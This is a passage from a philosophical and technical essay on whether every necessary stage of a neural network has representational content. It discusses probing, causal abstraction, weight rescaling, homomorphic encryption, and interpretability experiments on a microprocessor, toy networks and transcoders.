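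In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman describes a driver who has to collect her children from school without a map. She gets there by following the rule "take every second right turn". Yetman does not count the rule as a representation in the relevant sense, because it directs her without carrying information about the streets. The statement that the rule works would carry information, but she can follow the rule without having that statement in mind.

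The language model BERT is a harder case. Researchers tested it on whether one sentence follows from another, and it relied partly on a shortcut, answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. By this shortcut, "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the actor paid the doctor". According to Yetman, whether BERT represented the false principle behind its answers depends partly on whether the shortcut supports robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. The shortcut supports such behaviour on common test sets but not on sets designed to defeat it. The verdict on the same model's internal states can therefore change with the choice of test.

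### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan keeps the notion of content but gives it a smaller role. Her example is the filter that Marr placed at the start of vision, which blurs the pattern of light on the retina and then calculates the second derivative of brightness across the image. Where the result passes through zero, brightness is changing sharply. For Egan, the scientific theory proper consists of this mathematics, an account of how the visual system carries it out, and some general facts about the surroundings, such as that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects. The filter's states have mathematical content, because its inputs stand for the arguments of a function and its outputs for the values. The claim that the states represent light or edges belongs to what she calls an intentional gloss, which connects the mathematics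 to the ability we wanted to explain.

Egan uses a thought experiment to argue that the choice of everyday content depends partly on what makes an explanation easy to follow. A mechanism responds to edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows, and this helps the local animals to see. The mechanism computes the same function on both planets. A textbook written for both would have to say that it represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, and readers would find the book harder to use. If the mechanism's output helped with no task, theorists might give it no everyday content.

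On Egan's account, a stage can lack everyday content, and can gain or lose it without any internal change. It is much harder for a stage to lack mathematical content. Even the toy's third number would have some, since it is an input to the neuron's formula and would stand for the number 1. Egan acknowledges that the usual theories, which explain content by causes or by evolution, can't explain how a physical state comes to stand for a number. She also says mathematical content depends partly on scientists' preference for describing mechanisms with functions they already understand.

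Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what scientists gain by talking about representations and argues that we can answer without first defining the term. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. Researchers say that a pin in a slot represents an irregularity in the moon's motion, which identifies the part of the device that has to behave like that part of their model. A label for a network's activation can help researchers in the same way. But a stage for which no label is helpful still belongs in a causal model of the network.

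### Content inherited from an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues describe how a network's intermediate states could get content from the algorithm it implements. Suppose their matching algorithm from earlier compares a pair of shapes, then a pair of faces, then the two answers. If we assume the inputs and the final answer already have content, the variable for the second comparison represents whether the facial expressions match. The variable carries that information, the algorithm uses it, and the variable can be wrong. If somebody sets it to "different" when both faces are smiling, the algorithm gives a wrong answer. The two hidden units that correspond to this variable in the network then inherit its content.

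The network's second hidden row has no corresponding variable, so it inherits nothing from this algorithm. Yet the network needs it. Let a be 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and let b be the same for the faces. The four units in the row have the values max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b, and the network's output is

max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where 0 means that the two answers agree. (The published weights lack two minus signs that the example needs.) If the shapes differ and the faces match, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which correctly reports a disagreement. If somebody sets the row's first unit to 0, the output falls to 0 and the report is wrong.

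Whether this causally necessary stage appears to lack content depends on the chosen algorithm. A researcher could add one more variable, "the two answers agree", between the two checks and the output, and match it to the whole second row. The extended algorithm would fit the network just as well, and the row would get content from the new variable. If content comes only from a matching algorithm, a researcher can conclude only that a stage has no content relative to a particular algorithm.

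Inherited content can also be too easy to obtain. Real networks rarely line up neatly with an algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to re-describe a network's states before matching them. The next section covers a proof of how much this permits when the re-description is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit also registers whether the shapes match, but its output ignores this and copies the answer already computed. No single part registers whether the faces match, although an observer could work it out by comparing the two results. After suitable re-description, the original algorithm fits this circuit exactly. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but grant that we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the faces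 match. They think causal role alone is not enough when researchers want to predict how a system will handle new inputs or further training.

Errors create another difficulty. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as matching. A slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better, and by that algorithm the network has made no mistake, although it is natural to say that it misrepresents the pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, for example that it may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. Whether the network can make mistakes then depends on more than how well the algorithm fits the network.

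### Yetman's case for representations in language models

Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do. On this account, a system's state represents something if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The conditions are meant to exclude mere correlations. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the printer's ink, but a person navigating with it uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets.

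Yetman considers the rival explanation that a model works as a look-up table, retrieving stored responses. The main evidence against this comes from Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the rules or the board. They trained one version on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, including positions from the missing part, 99.98% of its moves were legal. This success could have several explanations, so Yetman also relies on interventions. Other researchers used a linear probe to find how the model encodes whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When they altered the activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

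This is strong evidence that the model represents the board, since it shows what information is present and that changing it has the expected effect. The same research shows that some moves need an explanation other than this representation. Late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is by then a legal move.

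Yetman concludes that interpretability is "safe from in-principle difficulties", arguing that its problems are familiar from other sciences. For instance, if removing a state changes nothing, a second state may have been enough to produce the same behaviour, and researchers can test for this by running the model repeatedly with different parts removed. This is a good defence of using these tools to look for representations, but it doesn't show that the tools would find every stage that matters, and Yetman doesn't claim that they would. The paper doesn't explain when a model relies on representations and when it relies on something else.

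Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails them might still be a representation. Yetman's advice on failed probes is also inconsistent. The paper rightly calls one probe's failure poor evidence that information is absent, but later infers from the failure of every attempted probe that the information is absent and that the model is probably using a non-representational strategy. More failures strengthen the case, but researchers can try only some of the possible probes.

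### Steps that have no vehicle of their own

So far we have assumed that we can ask what each stage of a system represents on its own. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, doubts that this is always possible. He opposes the view that each step of an algorithm has its own vehicle, a separate physical state that carries that step's content, and that the causal links between vehicles match the links between steps.

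In one of his cases, an experiment, monkeys watched moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether they should respond to the direction of movement or to the main colour, and they answered by looking to one side. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice. The researchers could not sort the cells into a separate group for each, so they looked at patterns across the whole population. Movement and colour both affected these patterns whatever the cue, but only the relevant one pushed the activity towards a choice.

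The philosopher Nicholas Shea says that one vehicle represents movement and colour together, another represents the cue, and a later stage represents the choice. Burnston objects that the evidence supports a single vehicle that varies in three ways just as well. He also cannot find a moment when the population represents the input but not yet the choice, because its activity always has some position on all the relevant dimensions.

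His other main case shows how further analysis can rule out an apparent step. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex fire in proportion to the value of the option an animal chooses, which suggests a stage that computes this value. Hunt and colleagues found that the correlation added nothing once they accounted for how quickly activity built up across the whole population. They concluded that the signal was a by-product of this build-up, which is faster when the options are more valuable.

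Burnston is not a sceptic about representation. He thinks a population has distinct vehicles for movement and colour if changes in movement and changes in colour affect its activity differently and those effects get the task done, even if exactly the same cells are involved. His argument is more convincing against the claim that every step must have a separate vehicle than as proof that these populations have no finer divisions, since a method that summarises a whole population will naturally describe the whole. A transformer's layers also operate in a fixed order, so researchers can at least separate earlier states from later ones. Within a layer, his concern applies fully, because a necessary stage may share its numbers with several others, and then asking what those numbers represent will not give one answer per stage.

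### One signal, several verdicts

The neuron in the toy model stays at zero until its weighted input exceeds a fixed threshold. Its value is 2 for "not good" and 0 for "very good", "not bad" and "very bad". What it represents, if anything, depends on the theory of representation.

On the loosest of the levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The usual measure is mutual information,

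I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If the four phrases are equally likely, the neuron carries 0.31 bits about whether the first word is "not", 0.31 bits about whether the second is "good", 0.81 bits about whether the phrase negates a pleasant word and 0.12 bits about the final verdict. At this level it represents all four. Baker and colleagues point out that the loosest level gives no general way to choose between such contents, and no way to identify mistakes. Someone wearing glasses that swap left and right may reach to the wrong side, but the visual system's states still carry as much information about where things are as they did before.

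The decodable-and-used criterion gives a more definite answer. A probe that checks whether the neuron is above 1 always distinguishes "not good" from the other phrases, and setting the neuron to 0 reverses the verdict on that phrase. By this criterion, the neuron represents that the phrase negates a pleasant word. When we considered only phrases ending in "good", the same criterion implied that the neuron represented negation, so adding two phrases to the test changed the content that the criterion assigns to it.

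More demanding theories require that the neuron could be wrong. Suppose we add "hardly" to the toy's vocabulary and give it the same starting numbers as "very". The neuron then stays at 0 for "hardly good". This is a mistake if the neuron represents negated pleasant words, but not if it represents pleasant words that follow "not". Someone has to choose between these descriptions before the neuron can count as mistaken.

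Ramsey's demand is harder to satisfy. The neuron adds up some numbers, subtracts another and passes on the result if it is positive. That description predicts everything the neuron does without assuming that it represents negation. Ramsey doesn't discuss this example, but by his standard the neuron looks like a relay. Egan could add that calling it a negation detector helps us see why the toy network gets "not good" right.

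| What a theory requires | The neuron | The third number, always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the state makes a difference to the output | represents | represents |
| the state carries information | represents several things at once | does not represent |
| the information is decodable and used | represents "a negated pleasant word" | does not represent |
| the state can also be wrong | represents, once we decide what counts as a mistake | does not represent |
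| content explains what the state does (Ramsey) | probably a relay | does not represent |
| the state is an input or output of a function (Egan's mathematical content) | represents the value of its formula | represents the number 1 |

### The dilemma

Only the requirements in the first and last rows of the table guarantee that both states have content. A researcher who adopts either one knows before examining a network that every state its output depends on has content, so confirming this reveals nothing about how that network works.

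Stricter requirements make content more informative. Saying that Othello-GPT represents the board means predicting what will happen when someone changes one of the represented squares, and that prediction could have been wrong. But a requirement that some states can fail may leave some necessary stages without content. Even the information requirement, which is not very strict, excludes the third number. An explanation that mentions only what states represent will then leave out something the output depends on. Researchers can still explain such a stage by describing what it does, such as setting a threshold.

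Ramsey thinks a theory can avoid being too loose or too strict, and he offers map-like structures as proof. If he is right, we can say that some states represent without saying that all of them do. That doesn't help someone who wants every necessary stage to have content, because Ramsey thinks the claim that a state represents is interesting only if other states might not. A particular network could still turn out to have content at every stage, even by a strict standard, but that would be a discovery about that network.

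## Formal results on how far representations and computation can come apart

To discover that a particular network has content at every stage, a researcher would have to study its activations and the effects of changing them. How much this evidence reveals depends on how closely a network's activity must correspond to what it computes. Results from linear algebra, cryptography and the theory of causal abstraction show that the correspondence can be very loose, but they don't establish how often this is true of trained networks.

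### Rescaling hidden activity

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. Let G be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

A network with the weights on the right gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activations are Gh instead of h.

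Suppose a network has two inputs, W₁ copies them into two hidden numbers, and W₂ adds these up. The matrix G = diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1. To keep the output the same, the weights in W₂ have to change from 1 and 1 to 0.1 and 10. Variance scales with the square of the factor, so the first hidden number's variance becomes 100 times larger and the second's 100 times smaller.

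| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| hidden activations for the input (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 30 and 0.4 |
| weights from hidden activations to output | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| output | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| hidden variances, if each input has variance 1 | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| second number's share of the hidden variance | 50% | 0.01% |

An autoencoder trained to copy the rescaled activations could ignore the second number and still reproduce 99.99% of their variance. Running the rest of the network on this copy would remove everything the second input contributes to the output, which is half of the output's variance if the inputs are independent. A nearly perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction keeps the information the network uses to produce its output.

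Other tools are less sensitive to the rescaling. An ordinary linear probe can read the second number however small it is, and setting that number to its average changes the output by the same amount in both networks. By the working definition, the number represents the second input both before and after the rescaling. The example therefore shows that the size of a signal is a poor guide to its importance, but it is no evidence for contentless stages.

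We can make the same change to a neuron that cuts off at zero, provided the factor is positive. In the toy model of negation, we could multiply the neuron's incoming weights by 10 and have it add −0.2n to the pleasantness number instead of −2n. Its value for "not good" would rise from 2 to 20, but the verdict on every phrase would stay the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible squared error on a task, assuming the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They then asked how much the hidden activity can differ between equally good solutions. Their main measure, taken from neuroscience, is a table of dot products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, which shows which inputs produce similar activity.

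Braun and colleagues found that this table can take almost any form. In one demonstration, a network placed items in a hierarchy of categories without error, while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing W₂ alone gives a network that computes a different function with exactly the same hidden activity. When they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, the accuracy depended mostly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A linear decoder also soon failed when they let a network's weights drift among equally good solutions.

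If a network's weights are as small as the task allows, the task and the inputs completely determine the table of similarities. The activations can still rotate, but rotation doesn't change dot products. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would favour such solutions. Good performance on a second set of data does not favour them, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does, provided that the quantity kept small is the hidden activity together with the output weights, which also fixes the table.

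Rescaling the network doesn't change the effect of input noise, because that noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which stays the same. But noise in the second layer's weights is multiplied by the hidden activations, whose average sum of squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Noise in the first layer's weights is multiplied by the second layer's weights, whose sum of squares rises by the same amount. The same weight noise in either layer therefore causes about fifty times as much squared error in the output.

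The complete proof covers only two-layer linear networks. For networks with thresholds, Braun and colleagues relied on changes known to preserve the output, and on simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations on 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. These results concern which solutions exist, whatever method produced them. Ordinary training may well not produce the strange ones, since many researchers think gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find solutions with small weights.

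### Computing on encrypted data

A simple probe can still read the hidden activity after rescaling, but homomorphic encryption can make that impossible. This technique allows calculations with encrypted data, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original data.

Addition modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of a sum, is enough to show the idea. Suppose we want to add 3 and 4 without revealing either. We add a random digit, called a mask, to each:

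- 3 masked by 8 gives 11, so we write 1;
- 4 masked by 9 gives 13, so we write 3.

Someone who knows neither the digits nor the masks adds 1 and 3 and gets 4. To recover the answer, we subtract the sum of the masks, 8 + 9 = 17, which is 7 modulo 10. This gives 4 − 7 = −3, which is 7 modulo 10, the sum of the original digits 3 and 4.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recover the first digit from its masked value. If every mask from 0 to 9 is equally likely, each digit produces each masked value equally often. The masked value then carries no information about the digit, and no probe, however powerful, can guess correctly more than one time in ten. This requires a new random mask for every calculation. If the mask were always 8, a masked value of 1 would always mean 3, and a probe would soon learn which digit each masked value represents.

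The masked value and the mask together still determine the digit. The masked value also has the right effect on the answer. Changing it from 1 to 2 changes the final result from 7 to 8, just as if the original digit had been 4. The probe fails because it receives only one of the two numbers, but a linear probe would fail even with both. A masked value of 3 with mask 0 stands for 3, and so does a masked value of 1 with mask 8. A linear classifier that outputs 3 for both of these points must also output 3 for the point halfway between them, a masked value of 2 with mask 4, which actually stands for 8.

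A neural network that used such masks would need to keep each mask in its activations until it had undone the masking. A researcher who recorded all the activations would therefore have enough information to recover the digits, but might not find them by probing one location at a time.

Masks of this kind do not work for multiplication. The masked values 1 and 3 multiply to 3, and the masks 8 and 9 multiply to 72, whose last digit is 2. Subtracting gives 1, but the last digit of 3 × 4 is 2. The error comes from products of a digit and a mask, which nobody can remove without knowing the digits. In 2009 Craig Gentry published a scheme that allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, which together can implement any logical circuit.

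A later version by Gentry and three colleagues is simpler to follow. Choose a secret odd number p, and encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, as

c = m + 2r + pq,

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt c, divide it by p, take the remainder, and check whether that is odd (1) or even (0). With p = 101, two encryptions of 1 are 1 + 2 × 3 + 101 × 7 = 714 and 1 + 2 × 2 + 101 × 5 = 510. Their product, 364,140, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, and 1 × 1 is indeed 1. Their sum, 1,224, leaves 12, which is even, and 1 + 1 is 0 when we count modulo 2.

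The remainders grow with each multiplication. If we multiply the product by 510 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175, but this is more than 101, so it becomes 74 and decrypts wrongly to 0. Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a smaller remainder, so the calculation can continue for as long as necessary, although it also makes the method slow.

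Unlike a single masked digit, a single encrypted number carries information about its bit, since anyone who knows p can read it, and a network could in principle hold p in its weights. With numbers of a realistic size, though, cryptographers know of no practical way to recover the bit without p. Information can therefore be present in one place and used in the computation, yet be unreadable by any probe that a researcher could feasibly train.

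In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which some features dominate a network's activity more than their role in its behaviour would suggest. They then use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a mismatch between representation and computation. They conclude that a system can compute systematically without holding its features in an easily decoded format, even when the format is designed to prevent decoding. Such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, they note, and they suggest that computational demands of this kind may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

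That suggestion is plausible, and it makes full encryption an unlikely explanation for a failed probe on an ordinary model. It applies less to milder cases, such as information divided between two places, because these need not require many extra resources. Encryption is also an extreme case of content that a method fails to detect, so here too a failed probe is not evidence that a stage lacks content.

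### An algorithm for every network

Causal abstraction seems better protected against such problems because it relies on interventions. But before matching each layer to an algorithm, researchers usually apply a reversible map, φ, that turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They assign some of these numbers to the algorithm's variables. To test a variable, they take its number from a run on one input, put it into a run on another, use φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into activations, and let the network finish. The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

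Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list that one could count off, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes it the clear winner.
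4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues regard these assumptions as reasonable. They prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail because a language model may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

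The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. It constructs a φ in which each new number takes a different value for every input, so any one of them identifies the input. The number assigned to each of the algorithm's variables therefore determines that variable's value. A swap creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, in which one number might identify input 12 while the rest identify input 7. φ⁻¹ is not yet defined for such a combination, so the proof maps it to unused activations from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations for this.

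A map built in this way already contains the right response to every possible swap, so the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an answer. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a reasonable amount of data. It also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, whereas a computer can represent only finitely many values. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

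Sutter and colleagues tested this first on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, as in Geiger and colleagues' matching task. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With more flexible maps, which were small neural networks, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible maps also scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

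They then gave language models from the Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The ability to produce the right name must have come largely from the map, which had learned to turn whatever the model's activations recorded about the sentence into activations that produced that name.

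One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50%, or chance, with every kind of map. In a follow-up, the flexible map scored above 99% on its own training examples when it had only 1,000 of them, but never above 55% with the usual 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but that map was probably too complicated to learn. Geiger and colleagues emphasise this difficulty in their reply to the theorem, but it is a weaker safeguard for researchers than they imply, because flexible maps did succeed for other algorithms and on untrained models.

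### Why a match may prove little, and what would help

A test supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the result more likely. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(match | the network uses the algorithm) / P(match | it does not).

With unrestricted maps, a match exists in both cases whenever the theorem's assumptions hold, so its existence gives no reason to prefer one algorithm for the task over another. A researcher could therefore write down an algorithm in which every variable has a clear meaning, match it perfectly to a network, and wrongly conclude that the network's processing consists of those meaningful steps.

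The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem no longer applies under this restriction, and the results in the Pythia experiments were more believable, since the linear score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear maps, but admit that they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

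Using a linear map also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and some networks don't. Researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although some variables occupy several dimensions. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss content that is there, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they propose. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

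Between these extremes, a researcher can report how the score rises as the map becomes more complex. Probing has the same problem, as Sutter and colleagues point out, and nobody has found a principled way to decide how much complexity a given accuracy justifies. It can help to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, just as researchers compare a probe with one trained on random labels, though this doesn't settle the question. For the largest Pythia model they tested, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly both before and after training, so its success on the trained model is not evidence of what training produced. A large gap between the two scores would be better evidence.

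Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard, but the inputs have to differ from the training data in a way that matters. The flexible maps scored well on new test sentences if the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that had not, the score was low. This is what we would expect from a map that encoded facts about particular names, since a map of how the model keeps track of any two names should also work on new ones.

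Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this point. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if running a program only requires that some mapping exists, almost any physical object runs almost any program. As with the circuit that computes its answer directly, Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use even a contrived map to control the output. But they deny that this always explains much. They expect a map to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs better if it follows how the network itself encodes information. They cite work in which researchers used only linear maps to find an algorithm's variables in a model, and could then better predict how the model would handle variants of the task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

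This is a good answer to which algorithm a network uses, but it doesn't settle whether that algorithm explains all of the network's processing. Even a restricted map can leave some of its new numbers without a counterpart in the algorithm, and the output may depend on them. The proof itself needs such numbers, because at least one number in each layer corresponds to no variable but preserves information about earlier steps that later steps need. To show that the matched variables fully explain the processing, a researcher would also have to test the unmatched numbers, including by setting them to values that no input produces.

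## Experiments on systems whose workings are known

Nobody has a complete list of the steps inside an ordinary language model, so researchers have no reference for checking whether an analysis has left a step out. Some have therefore tried their methods on systems they already understood, because people had designed them or chosen exactly which functions they would learn.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

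*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so every transistor could be simulated. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

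Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would recover some of this hierarchy.

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| group transistors by their connections | several types of transistor | there is one physical type, though some groups do share a job, such as storing data |
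| disable one transistor at a time | some transistors belong to one game | no transistor is specific to a game |
| relate switching to the brightness of the last pixel | some transistors respond to brightness | the five examples shown have no direct role in it |
| correlate pairs of transistors | transistors are nearly independent | their activity is strongly coordinated across larger groups |
| average the activity of each region | regions have rhythms, as in a brain | the rhythms are by-products |
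| test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | in Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) doesn't affect the other registers | it does |
| describe all activity as a mixture of six patterns | some patterns match the clock and the read-write signal | both signals are real and important |

Jonas and Kording disabled individual transistors by forcing them to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed and 186 that only one needed. The last 186 help with simple functions such as adding binary digits, and presumably only one of the games depended on them during start-up. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

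The other 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The chip may still need some of them, because forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it is normally on throughout start-up, even if the game would fail with it off.

The search for six patterns came closest to the truth. Jonas and Kording compared the patterns with 25 signals they knew to be important. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But these matches do not show that the chip fetches instructions or adds numbers.

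The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once. Jonas and Kording expect that they would learn more from disabling transistors if they could make the chip repeat a single operation. People who study language models have an advantage here because they can choose their inputs. Jonas and Kording also say that they could have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contained adders. Such a search depends on already suspecting what is there, which is a problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation.

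### Two features that a network computes equally well

The chip is not a neural network, and its engineers did not choose it to suit these methods. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran a cleaner test. They trained a small network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to answer two unrelated questions:

easy feature = A,

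hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The easy feature repeats one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining inputs are noise. After training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on inputs that were not in its training data.

The researchers then examined the last hidden layer. Only one linear step separates this layer from the answers, so both features do the same job there. To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature f, they used linear regression to predict the activations from f and calculated

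R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations).

Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the easy feature in this experiment explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

A simplified case shows how this makes two common methods misleading. Suppose the layer contains two numbers, 3e and h, where e is 1 or −1 depending on the easy feature and h is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, so its first component is the easy feature, with 90% of the variance. A researcher who kept only that component would lose the hard feature. In the trained network, the first two components split the inputs into two clusters according to the easy feature, with little sign of the hard one.

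Representational similarity analysis compares networks by correlating their similarity tables, such as the tables of dot products that Braun and colleagues used. In the simplified case, the entry for inputs 1 and 2 is

9e₁e₂ + h₁h₂.

Over many random inputs, this table correlates at 0.99 with the table for a network that computes only e, and at 0.11 with the table for a network that computes only h. Similarly, the trained networks that computed both features looked much like those that computed only the easy one. In a further experiment, networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs.

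Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features. They took the difference between the activations predicted when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added a multiple of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. They could flip all of the network's answers about either feature without affecting its answers about the other, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a much smaller change, as expected, because the two values of a weakly represented feature lie closer together.

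The bias has at least two causes. Networks tend to represent more strongly whatever they learn first, and they learn easy features first. Even before training, a linear probe can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. It can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first only, or the second only". These methods produce different intermediate results, and neither set can be fully recovered from the other. To include all such results, the researchers predicted the activations from the 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z instead of from the hard feature alone. With both changes, the gap disappeared or, in some cases, reversed slightly.

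Researchers can't simply correct for difficulty, because other details of training also matter and the bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Features present in only 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to take up more. One family of image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape took longer to learn. Some small networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly after long training with a popular optimiser and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

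The easy feature is real, the network uses it, and two networks that share it have something in common, so Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop analysing representations. They worry that the analysis is incomplete, and describe a possible "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features with the strongest signals and neglect others that matter as much. Ignoring variance wouldn't help, because most directions in the layer have no effect on the answers.

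They also explain why causal tests alone don't solve the problem. Researchers usually intervene on features already found with regression or principal components, so confirming that those features matter doesn't reveal features those methods missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. They recommend starting from a full description of behaviour and asking what accounts for each part of it.

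Flipping the easy feature in this network would have shown that the explanation was incomplete, because the answers to the hard question would have stayed the same. But the experimenters had information about this network that nobody has about a language model. It had only two outputs, and they knew what both meant. They also needed to know which four inputs mattered before they could trace the hard feature's intermediate results.

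### A transcoder that memorises what the network does not

A probe could easily read the hard feature once somebody knew to look for it, unlike the digits in a homomorphic encryption scheme. Transcoders can cause a different problem. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it in a different way.

Olah's example is a layer that computes absolute values exactly. For each number xᵢ in its input, the output is

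yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ),

so it needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random inputs almost exactly recovers these neurons as its features.

Olah then made one particular input appear again and again in the training data. This input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

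p × max(0, λ(p·x) − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives p·p = 3, so the feature has strength 1 and outputs exactly p. An input with a 1 only in first place gives max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, and the feature stays off.

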